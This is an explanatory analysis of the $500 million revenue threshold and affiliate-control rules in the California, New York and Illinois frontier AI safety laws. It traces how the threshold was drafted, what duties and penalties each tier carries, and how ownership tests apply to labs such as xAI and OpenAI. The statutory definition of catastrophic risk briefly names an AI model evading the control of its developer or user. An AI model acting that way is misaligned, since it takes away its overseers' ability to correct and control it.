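# Revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws and the question of which revenue counts

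## What the three state laws say and what turns on revenue

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the safety of the largest AI models. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), sorts their content into transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws share most of their wording, and each divides the companies that train such models into two tiers. Any company that trains a large enough model has some basic duties, such as reporting serious accidents to the state. Such a company has many more duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety plan, send the state summaries of its risk assessments and, in Illinois, hire an independent auditor every year. The main civil penalties in all three states apply only to this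 upper tier.

The $500 million revenue threshold can be hard to apply. Some AI developers belong to groups that earn most of their money from advertising or retail, and others sell through partners that keep part of what the customer pays. Whether that money counts can decide which tier a developer is in, and the three legislatures left much of that question open.

### The three laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly a disclosure law. Developers must publish certain documents and report certain incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to train or release a model. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general brings any lawsuit for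 penalties.

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on December 19, 2025, on condition, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, that lawmakers pass agreed changes bringing it closer to California's law. She signed the follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on March 27, 2026, as bill S 8828, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The Assembly's print of the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it with a new one, effective January 1, 2027.

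The repealed first version had no revenue test. It defined large developers as those that had spent over $5 million on computing for any one frontier model and over $100 million in total, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. A model also generally had to cost more than $100 million in computing before the act covered it. Some law-firm notes still describe the $100 million test as current law, but the codified text contains no cost test.

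Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), registration with the state and the whistleblower rules start then, and the safety framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028.

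New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services known as DIGIT, opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the statute nor the state's announcement lists the companies covered. Each developer therefore has to work out its own tier.

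### From foundation model to large frontier developer

The revenue test builds on a series of definitions. A foundation model, such as the model behind a chatbot, is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^26. Operations from the developer's later fine-tuning count toward this compute threshold, along with those from the original training run.

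A frontier developer is a person, in practice usually a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. This definition doesn't depend on revenue, so a start-up with no customers becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run.

All three laws use revenue to define a large frontier developer. The California Legislature defined it as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses the same wording, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, apart from two added commas. All three define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries.

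Because the definition counts revenues "collectively", a developer with sales of $60 million and a parent with separate sales of $450 million cross the threshold together, though neither would alone. The total must exceed $500 million in the last full calendar year, so a fast-growing company can sell at a rate far above the threshold for months before the law treats it as large. The definition does not limit revenues to sales of AI or to sales made in the state. None of the three legislatures defined "gross revenues" or "control".

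Short summaries tend to lose some of this detail. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes large frontier developers as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, without mentioning affiliates. For a developer with a rich parent company, that is the most important omission. A comparison chart by the policy analyst Justine Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, labels the test a "cost threshold", though the test measures revenue, not spending.

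The states' definitions of a frontier developer differ in tense. In California and New York, it is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. In Illinois, it is someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" one. A company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and then stopped training is plainly still a frontier developer in California. In Illinois, it could argue from the present tense that it no longer is one, whatever its revenue. This is not a strong argument, because Illinois also attaches duties to deploying a model, and Latham & Watkins treats the three states' definitions as materially identical.

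New York and Illinois also define "person", but California's chapter on frontier AI does not. Both definitions cover individuals, partnerships, companies and any "nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". This matters for revenue because an affiliate must be a person. An individual who controls an AI developer and several other businesses fits the definition, but a government that owns a stake in a developer apparently does not.

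New York's act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. The location requirement applies to the model and does not limit the revenue threshold to revenue earned in New York.

### Duties in each tier

The duties also refer to catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident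 is harm from such a risk, or one of several narrower events, such as a theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury.

California and Illinois each put their duties in a single act, while New York divides its duties among separate sections of its General Business Law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) covers publication, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* covers reports to the state, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) covers registration.

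| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Alert an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
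| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Every frontier developer | Yes | No such rule | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
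| Send the state summaries of assessed risks from internal use of models | Large only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the regulator | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Make no materially false statement about following the framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large only | Yes | No such rule | Yes |
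| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No such rule | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
| Commission an independent compliance audit each year | Large only | No such rule | No such rule | From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

In the basic transparency report, a developer only has to give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this concerns safety testing. Only developers above the revenue threshold must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. If a frontier developer below the threshold tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, the three acts do not require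 it to publish the results.

Most of the laws' substance is in the safety framework, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using models inside the company. A large frontier developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. Many AI companies had already published documents of this kind voluntarily, and the duty to comply lets a state enforce the promises in them. A developer below the revenue threshold may publish a framework too, but these laws do not require it to comply with it.

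In California and Illinois, the ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer and protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Only large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern. The first version of New York's law also protected employees, but the 2026 amendment removed that section, according to Cooley.

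A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement has to name the developer, its offices in the state, its contacts and certain owners. For a privately held company, those owners are everyone with an interest of 5 percent or more. Illinois has a nearly identical rule. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so readers will be able to see which companies accept that they count as large frontier developers.

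Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The auditor has access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, and then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The first version of New York's law also required an audit, but the amendment removed it.

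From January 2027, Illinois requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, but it does not require them to have a framework until 2028. This gap is probably harmless, because a developer that also falls under the California or New York law will have a framework anyway.

### Penalties

California's penalty provision, section 22757.15, applies only to a "large frontier developer". It covers failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident and not following the developer's own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

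Two of those violations, the unreported incident and the false statement about catastrophic risk, breach duties that apply to every frontier developer. Suppose a developer with group revenue of $300 million trains a frontier model, and thieves steal its weights and use them to cause a death. Section 22757.13 gives the developer 15 days to report the incident. If it doesn't, it has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot seek the civil penalty because the developer is not large. If its group revenue were $501 million, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the same failure to report.

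New York and Illinois also limit these penalties to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) authorizes a penalty "where a large frontier developer fails" in one of the ways on California's list. Illinois adds failure to have the audit done. Both states set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Gluck also lists injunctive or declaratory relief among the New York remedies, but the codified section provides only for the money penalty.

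The limit seems to be deliberate, not a drafting slip that two states then copied. According to the California findings, lawmakers wanted to follow the frontier of the technology "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This reason fits the limit loosely, since a company that has trained a frontier model is not obviously behind the frontier. Still, when New York's lawmakers rewrote their penalty section in 2026, they cut the maximums from $10 million and $30 million and applied the new ones only to large frontier developers. Illinois lawmakers had both texts to work from and also limited their penalties to large frontier developers.

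The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that can owe them. For a group above the threshold, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and a $3 million penalty is at most 0.6 percent. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but for a company just above the threshold, the framework, the regular summaries and the Illinois audit may well cost more than the fines it risks.

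The duties on developers below the revenue threshold still have some force. All three acts leave obligations under other laws in place, so a concealed incident might come up in a lawsuit on other grounds. However, New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for violations of the act itself.

California's whistleblower rules are the clearest exception to the revenue limit. They are in the Labor Code, outside the chapter with the penalty provision, and they let an employee sue any frontier developer. Once the employee shows that protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The court can order temporary relief and award attorney's fees. The Illinois General Assembly copied the ban on retaliation but not these provisions for lawsuits, and it did not include retaliation in its list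 of penalized violations. An Illinois employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, whether or not the developer is large.

New York and Illinois also have a fine of $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement. The better reading is that this fine depends on revenue too, because the section requires the statement only from large frontier developers. But the fine applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither state defined, so read literally it might reach a developer with little revenue and a very large model.

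## Why lawmakers chose $500 million

California lawmakers added the $500 million figure to SB 53 on September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. They left no explanation for choosing that number. Their committees gave general reasons for a test based on a developer's size, and successive drafts show how the threshold changed from the cost of training a model to a company's revenue.

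| Date | Bill or proposal | Developers singled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train |
| March 2025 | SB 53, early draft | Those whose model took at least $100 million of computing to train |
| July 7, 2025 | Anthropic's proposal | Those with revenue around $100 million, or research or capital spending around $1 billion a year |
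| July 8, 2025 | SB 53 | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations |
| July 16, 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | The same, if their revenue exceeded $100 million |
| September 5, 2025 | SB 53, final text | The same, if their revenue and their affiliates' revenue together exceeded $500 million |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act (New York), first version | Those with a frontier model and more than $100 million in total computing costs |
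| March 2026 | RAISE Act, chapter amendment | California's final test |

### From training cost to revenue

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, the year before. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Coverage depended only on the model, so a start-up with no sales would have been covered once it spent enough on computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which reviewed the bill that year, cited the cost threshold as evidence that the requirements were "not onerous".

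Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing in his veto message that a focus on only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues as well as large models. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. That difference helps reconcile the two decisions, but his objection to focusing on size applies to both bills.

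SB 53 started in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The draft described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) kept the old $100 million figure, defining a "developer" as someone who had trained a foundation model with computing power costing at least that much. On July 8 Wiener turned it into a disclosure bill that used only the compute threshold. The new draft included a finding that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that was right, the compute threshold already limited the bill to wealthy developers, and a separate test of wealth would have added nothing.

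That version lasted eight days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the July 16 hearing, lists amendments that Wiener had accepted. One added a second condition, annual gross revenues above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The committee said the purpose was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The amendments also deleted the finding about highly resourced developers, which no longer fit because a company could now pass the compute threshold and still count as too small.

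The committee took the $100 million figure, California's first revenue threshold, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the companies that lawmakers wanted to regulate. Nine days earlier, on July 7, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had proposed disclosure rules for the largest developers, with exemptions for smaller ones. Anthropic gave two examples of cutoffs it had discussed internally: annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. It invited start-ups to comment on the right level and gave no calculation for either number.

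The committee adopted only the revenue half of the proposal, which matters because a developer can have a great deal of money long before it has many customers. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells $40 million of services. It would count as large under Anthropic's spending example but small under a revenue threshold of either $100 million or $500 million. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether lawmakers were meant to choose between the spending and revenue figures or whether a developer could qualify by meeting either one.

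The committee also justified the amendment by citing the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. The group's June 2025 report had called training compute an imperfect basis for regulation, best used as an easy first filter for finding developers that might deserve closer scrutiny. The committee presented the revenue test as a response to this criticism. The report is an odd choice of support, because it also warned against thresholds based on the properties of a developer. The group argued that small companies can build influential and risky models, and that company-wide figures can bring in big firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. A revenue test also exempts some developers that the compute filter identified, without anyone giving their models the closer scrutiny the group had in mind.

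### From $100 million to $500 million

The July draft had a single tier. Every duty in the bill applied only to frontier developers with revenue above $100 million.

The September 5 amendments changed both parts of this arrangement. For the next hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers also dropped the independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to redefine who counted as a large developer. Assembly staff repeated the list in their floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). They did not say in either document who had asked for the higher figure or why it rose fivefold.

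The opponents whose September letter the committee printed had not asked for the increase to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They had made the same request in July and repeated it after reading the $500 million version, so if the increase was a concession to them, it did not address their stated objection. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, spent part of its July letter criticizing a $100 million compute cost threshold that the bill no longer contained. The confusion is understandable because one draft used $100 million as a threshold for training cost and another used it for revenue.

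Under the September amendments, a developer with revenue of $300 million had only the basic duties instead of the full set. A developer with revenue of $50 million, which the July draft had not covered, now had the basic duties too.

The final text also counts affiliates' revenue, while the July amendment counted only the revenue of "the person" who trained the model. A developer with $60 million in sales whose parent has separate sales of $450 million was below the $100 million line in July but is above the $500 million line now. The committee listed the increase as a narrowing of the bill. It was one for independent companies, but the September changes made some subsidiaries of rich groups large developers.

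None of the legislative analyses gives a calculation for either figure. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), written in August when the threshold was still $100 million, was the most natural place for one. It estimated what the bill would cost the state, including about $2 million a year for the Department of Justice, but not what a safety framework or an audit would cost a developer. An estimate of developers' costs would help in deciding how much revenue makes the burden reasonable. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes Wiener as saying that the bill "only focuses on well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development", but he supports this with the cost of training and never mentions revenue. Lawmakers most likely reached $500 million through bargaining, by multiplying an illustrative number by five.

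### New York takes over California's number

By July 2025, New York's Legislature had passed its own bill, with a test based on computing costs that lawmakers later repealed. The lower of the test's two limits, $5 million for a single model, mattered only for models produced by distillation, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *The RAISE Act* (2025). In distillation, a developer uses a frontier model to train a smaller one, so the lower limit meant that the act covered some fairly cheap models derived from expensive ones.

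When Governor Hochul signed that version in December, DLA Piper noted reports that revenue would replace the cost figures, and the chapter amendment later made that change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that closer alignment with SB 53 could help large developers comply in several states. That is a good reason to copy California, but it would apply equally if California had chosen $200 million or $2 billion. Illinois later enacted the same figure. That three states agree on $500 million is therefore weak evidence that the number is right, because two of them were following the first.

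The change altered which companies count as large in New York. A start-up that spent $150 million training a frontier model and had no sales would have met the first version's test but now has only the basic duties. A company with revenue above $500 million that trained such a model for $80 million would have fallen outside the first version but now counts as large.

As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size will eventually fall below any fixed cost limit. Chamber of Progress complained in its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a cost threshold does not account for the constantly changing price of compute. A revenue threshold avoids this problem. This is probably the best technical argument for switching from cost to revenue, though the California committees did not use it.

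### Whether revenue tracks risk

The practical case for a size test is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs people to write a safety framework, assess its models and file reports, however little it sells. If a compliance program costs $5 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in annual sales, 1 percent for one with $500 million and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion.

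Even Neil Chilson, a technology policy writer who criticizes the bill, accepts part of this argument. In *More on SB 53* (2025), written as the bill approached its final votes, he grants that programs on this scale are expensive. He writes that exempting smaller firms arguably keeps the law from shielding incumbents from competition and could encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs.

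Anthropic gave a different reason when it wrote to the Assembly in support of the bill, saying that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The claim that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models does little to support a revenue threshold, because the compute threshold already excludes companies without such models. The revenue threshold spares only companies that have trained a frontier model or started to.

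Chilson thinks the revenue exemption makes little sense on the bill's own reasoning. If lawmakers worry about what a model can do, its developer's income is irrelevant: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." (FLOP here means the operations used in training.) He attributes the exemption to coalition-building by Wiener. He isn't asking for wider coverage, though, because he thinks the risks are small and the bill costs more than it is worth for companies of every size.

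The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a similar argument, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. But DeepSeek became known for getting strong results from relatively little computing power, so the example counts against the compute threshold at least as much as against a revenue test.

Chilson is right on the narrow point. Revenue is an unreliable sign of how many people use a model, and so of how many chances there are to misuse it. A model that anyone can download for free may have millions of users and bring in almost nothing, while a retailer can earn billions even if few people use its AI. Low revenue might even go with higher risk, if a company short of money spends less on testing and security.

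Lawmakers used revenue as a proxy for a developer's ability to pay, and compute as the proxy for danger. The enacted text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), tells the state's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year. The department should make sure that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier of AI development and that "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise described the two tiers as a way to place the stricter duties on better-resourced developers.

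A start-up with a frontier model must still meet the basic duties, which partly answers Chilson's objection. But the start-up is exempt from the duties most closely tied to danger and from the civil penalties. If two companies train equally capable models, the public may learn much less about one company because it has fewer customers.

In finding (n) of SB 53, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. Chilson reads this as close to admitting that the exemption is provisional, and he advises firms that rely on it to plan for it to be narrowed or removed.

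The drafting history complicates his reading a little. The July 8 draft, which had no revenue test, already contained finding (n) and the finding about not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That draft left out only companies that had not trained a large enough model. Lawmakers kept both findings when they added the revenue threshold, which probably explains why the purpose stated in the findings fits the threshold so loosely. Read literally, finding (n) covers a frontier developer with low revenue, but its drafters were probably not thinking of one.

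Lawmakers also weakened the procedure for acting on that finding. The July draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, though not to bring in less well-resourced companies. If the attorney general concluded that such companies might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required the attorney general to report promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to deal with it. Under the final act, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations, the first of which are due by January 1, 2027. The department may suggest a lower revenue threshold or a different test, but it has no specific duty to report on dangerous developers with little revenue, and only the Legislature can change the definition.

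## Whose revenue is added together: affiliates and control

The three state laws apply the $500 million threshold to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates. The California Legislature defined "affiliate" in one sentence, which the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly copied word for word. The definition works well for a subsidiary that its parent owns outright. It is much harder to apply to large minority shareholders, founders with several companies, and investment funds, and many AI developers have such owners.

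### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition starts from "a specified person", here the company that trained the frontier model, and looks for others connected to it by control.

A person "controlling" the developer is above it in the group. This is usually a parent company, but in New York and Illinois it can also be an individual, such as a founder who holds most of the votes. A person "controlled by" the developer is below it. If a lab buys a software company, that company's sales count toward the total.

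The phrase "under common control with" covers companies controlled by the same owner as the developer. If a holding company owns both an AI lab and a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' sales count toward the lab's revenue threshold, even if the two businesses have never dealt with each other.

Control can also run "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", so a group can't shrink the total by placing a shell company between the parent and the lab. A parent can keep control through a chain of companies even as its financial share becomes small. If a parent owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a lab, the parent has a claim to only 36 percent of the lab's profits, but it can outvote everyone else at each level. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives a similar example in its rules on which mergers companies must report. An investor has a right to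 half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each partnership has a right to a third of the profits of another business. The FTC attributes both thirds to the investor, who therefore controls the business while receiving only a third of its profits.

A lab with revenue of $30 million and a parent that earns $480 million from other businesses have $510 million together, so the lab is a large frontier developer. (This assumes that neither sells to the other, because it is unclear whether sales between affiliates count.)

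None of the three laws scales an affiliate's revenue by ownership share. A parent that owns 51 percent of the lab therefore adds all $480 million of its own revenue, just as it would if it owned 100 percent. A shareholder without control adds nothing. If the parent reduced its stake to 30 percent, the lab's total would be either $510 million or $30 million, depending on what "control" means.

Foreign companies and nonprofits probably count as affiliates too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *How does SBA determine affiliation?* states that the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that decides which firms are small enough for its programs, counts the receipts of all domestic and foreign affiliates, whether or not they operate for profit. The state definitions have no equivalent sentence, but they don't exclude foreign companies or nonprofits.

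California's SB 53 also leaves "person" undefined. Section 31032 of the state's Financial Code has nearly the same definition of affiliate but adds the words "other than a natural person". SB 53 has no such exclusion, so an individual who controls a lab is probably an affiliate in California as well.

Even when individuals don't count as affiliates, two companies controlled by the same individual are still affiliates of each other, because they are companies under common control. The exclusion removes only the individual's own income from the sum, which will rarely matter next to the companies' sales.

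A foreign state that owns a lab is apparently not an affiliate in New York or Illinois, where an organization must be nongovernmental to be a "person". But if the state also owns an oil company, the two companies are under common control, so by the same reasoning a literal reading of the laws would count the oil revenue. Under the FTC's merger rules, control by the same foreign state is not enough to group two corporations. None of the three legislatures wrote a similar rule, although a developer could argue that a state-owned oil company is not "nongovernmental" and so is not a person either.

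### How other laws define control

The affiliate definition is stock legal wording, and lawmakers who use it often define control as well. California's *Financial Code section 1470*, which deals with companies that banks invest in, has almost the same sentence as SB 53 and then gives "control" the meaning in section 1250. Under section 1250, a person controls a company if they have the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of its voting securities, or to direct its management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. The code presumes that anyone with 10 percent of the voting securities has this second kind of power, and it lets the state's banking regulator decide whether control exists in fact.

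California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) considered a case in which an investor's share of a company rose from 5 percent to 22.96 percent. The increase triggered the presumption of control even though the share was still below 25 percent.

The percentages vary even within the Financial Code. California's *Financial Code section 31038* sets the threshold for control at 35 percent of the votes instead of 25, and presumes control from 20 percent instead of 10. A shareholder can rebut the presumption with evidence. A holder of 30 percent of the votes therefore has control under the section with the 25 percent threshold, but is only presumed to have it under section 31038.

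Both sections contain two exclusions that would be useful for AI companies. A person does not have control merely by being a director, officer or employee, and a commercial contract for goods or nonmanagement services does not give control. Large labs depend heavily on cloud companies for computing power, and without the second exclusion a supplier could argue that it belongs to a lab's group, or be included in the group against its will.

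The California Consumer Privacy Act defines control as holding more than 50 percent of any class of voting shares, controlling the election of most directors, or having the power to exercise a controlling influence over management. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), an unrelated privacy bill, reprints this definition. The act has its own revenue threshold, originally $25 million, but it doesn't pool revenue as SB 53 does. A business must first qualify by itself, and the act then extends to a parent or subsidiary only if the two share a brand and consumers' personal information. Under SB 53, a parent's revenue counts even if it and the lab share neither.

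The California Legislature's *Government Code Section 82015.5* (2019), which covers political donations, adds an owner's donations to those of any entity it owns more than 50 percent of. It exempts entities that decide on their donations independently. SB 53 has no such exemption, so a lab that makes all its own decisions about training and safety still has to count its parent's revenue.

Under the FTC's rules, holding exactly 50 percent of the votes is enough for control, and so is a contractual power to name at least half of a corporation's directors. If two companies each own half of a joint venture, both control it under the FTC's rules, but neither is a majority owner under the donation rules. A shareholder with 30 percent and no power over the board does not have control under either set of rules.

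The SBA's rules are the broadest of the group. Under them, anyone with the power to control a company has control, even if they never use that power. A minority shareholder can have control if its block of votes is large compared with the others, or if it can block ordinary board decisions. Vetoes that only protect an investment, such as those over a merger or a bankruptcy, do not count. The SBA also treats stock options and convertible securities as if their holders had already exercised them, and it considers shared managers, family ties and economic dependence. *Control*, a definition in the Code of Federal Regulations for federal reviews of foreign investment, also covers unexercised power and a "dominant minority" of the votes.

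The choice between these tests matters most for a shareholder with around a quarter of the votes. The last column shows the result of each test for a 27 percent stake.

| Area of law | Main tests for control | Does a 27 percent voting stake give control? |
|---|---|---|
| The three frontier AI laws | None stated | Unclear |
| California banking, section 1250 | 25 percent of any class of votes, or power to direct management, presumed from 10 percent | Yes |
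| California Financial Code, section 31038 | 35 percent of any class of votes, or power to direct management, presumed from 20 percent | Yes, unless the holder rebuts the presumption |
| California consumer privacy | More than 50 percent of any class of votes, most board seats, or a controlling influence | Only with power over most board seats or a controlling influence |
| California political donations | More than 50 percent ownership | No |
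| Federal merger notification | At least 50 percent of votes, or power to name half the directors | Only with power to name half the directors |
| Federal small-business programs | At least 50 percent of votes, a comparatively large block, or other ties | Depends on the other holdings and ties |

A court would probably ask who has the power to direct the developer's management and policies, since several of these tests include some version of that question. It could not simply borrow one of their percentages, because lawmakers wrote each for a particular statute. A shareholder with a majority of the votes would normally have the power to direct the developer, but a minority shareholder would need something more, such as the right to choose directors.

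Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors a broad reading of control. But a developer could argue that it needs fair notice before it owes a penalty of up to $1 million, and that a law that doesn't define control doesn't give that notice. The argument from purpose is also weaker than it seems, because lawmakers wanted to reach well-resourced developers, and a developer can't spend a large shareholder's revenue.

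New York's article includes a section on rulemaking authority, so the state's regulator may be able to define control by regulation. In California, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations must consider whether developers can easily tell that the act covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. A fixed ownership percentage would be easier to apply and verify than a test of influence. It would also be easier to avoid, since an investor could stop at 49.9 percent and keep most of its influence through contracts.

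### The definition applied to real owners

OpenAI, Anthropic and some of their rivals earn enough on their own that counting their affiliates' revenue no longer changes which tier they are in. But a younger lab with the same kind of owner and far less revenue could land in a different tier depending on how the law defines an affiliate.

**xAI and SpaceX.** xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has been part of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026. Full ownership gives SpaceX control under every test above, so its revenue from launches and satellite internet counts. That revenue would also count if SpaceX ran xAI as an internal division rather than a subsidiary, because a division is not a separate legal person and SpaceX itself would be the developer.

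Whether the group also includes Tesla is arguable. Musk is Tesla's chief executive and largest shareholder, but he has well under half of its votes, so Tesla would be outside the group under the FTC's 50 percent test. Under the California banking rule, his stake is large enough to raise a presumption that he controls Tesla, which would put it under common control with xAI. The answer doesn't affect xAI, because SpaceX's revenue already puts the group over the threshold, but it would matter for a founder whose other companies were smaller.

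The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, received about 26 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company in the October 2025 restructuring. Although this is a minority stake, the foundation is clearly an affiliate because it also has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. That right gives it control under the privacy act, the FTC's rules and any test based on power over management.

The OpenAI foundation's nonprofit status makes no difference to this. In one FTC example, a charitable foundation and a university set up a nonprofit hospital and are each entitled to half of its surplus, and the FTC treats both as controlling it. The OpenAI foundation's own income may add little to the total, and it is uncertain whether donations count as revenue. Any other business the foundation came to control would also join the group.

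**Microsoft and OpenAI.** Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company after the same restructuring. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so both percentages may now be lower. If Microsoft's shares carry ordinary votes, a 27 percent stake would give it control under the California banking rule but not under the FTC's.

The SBA presumes that two minority shareholders each have control if their stakes are about the same size and together are large compared with any other holding. Stakes of 27 and 26 percent seem to qualify, so Microsoft might be presumed to control OpenAI. Microsoft would have a good rebuttal, since the foundation chooses the board. That is also the best reason to think that Microsoft is not OpenAI's affiliate under the state laws, though this conclusion is arguable.

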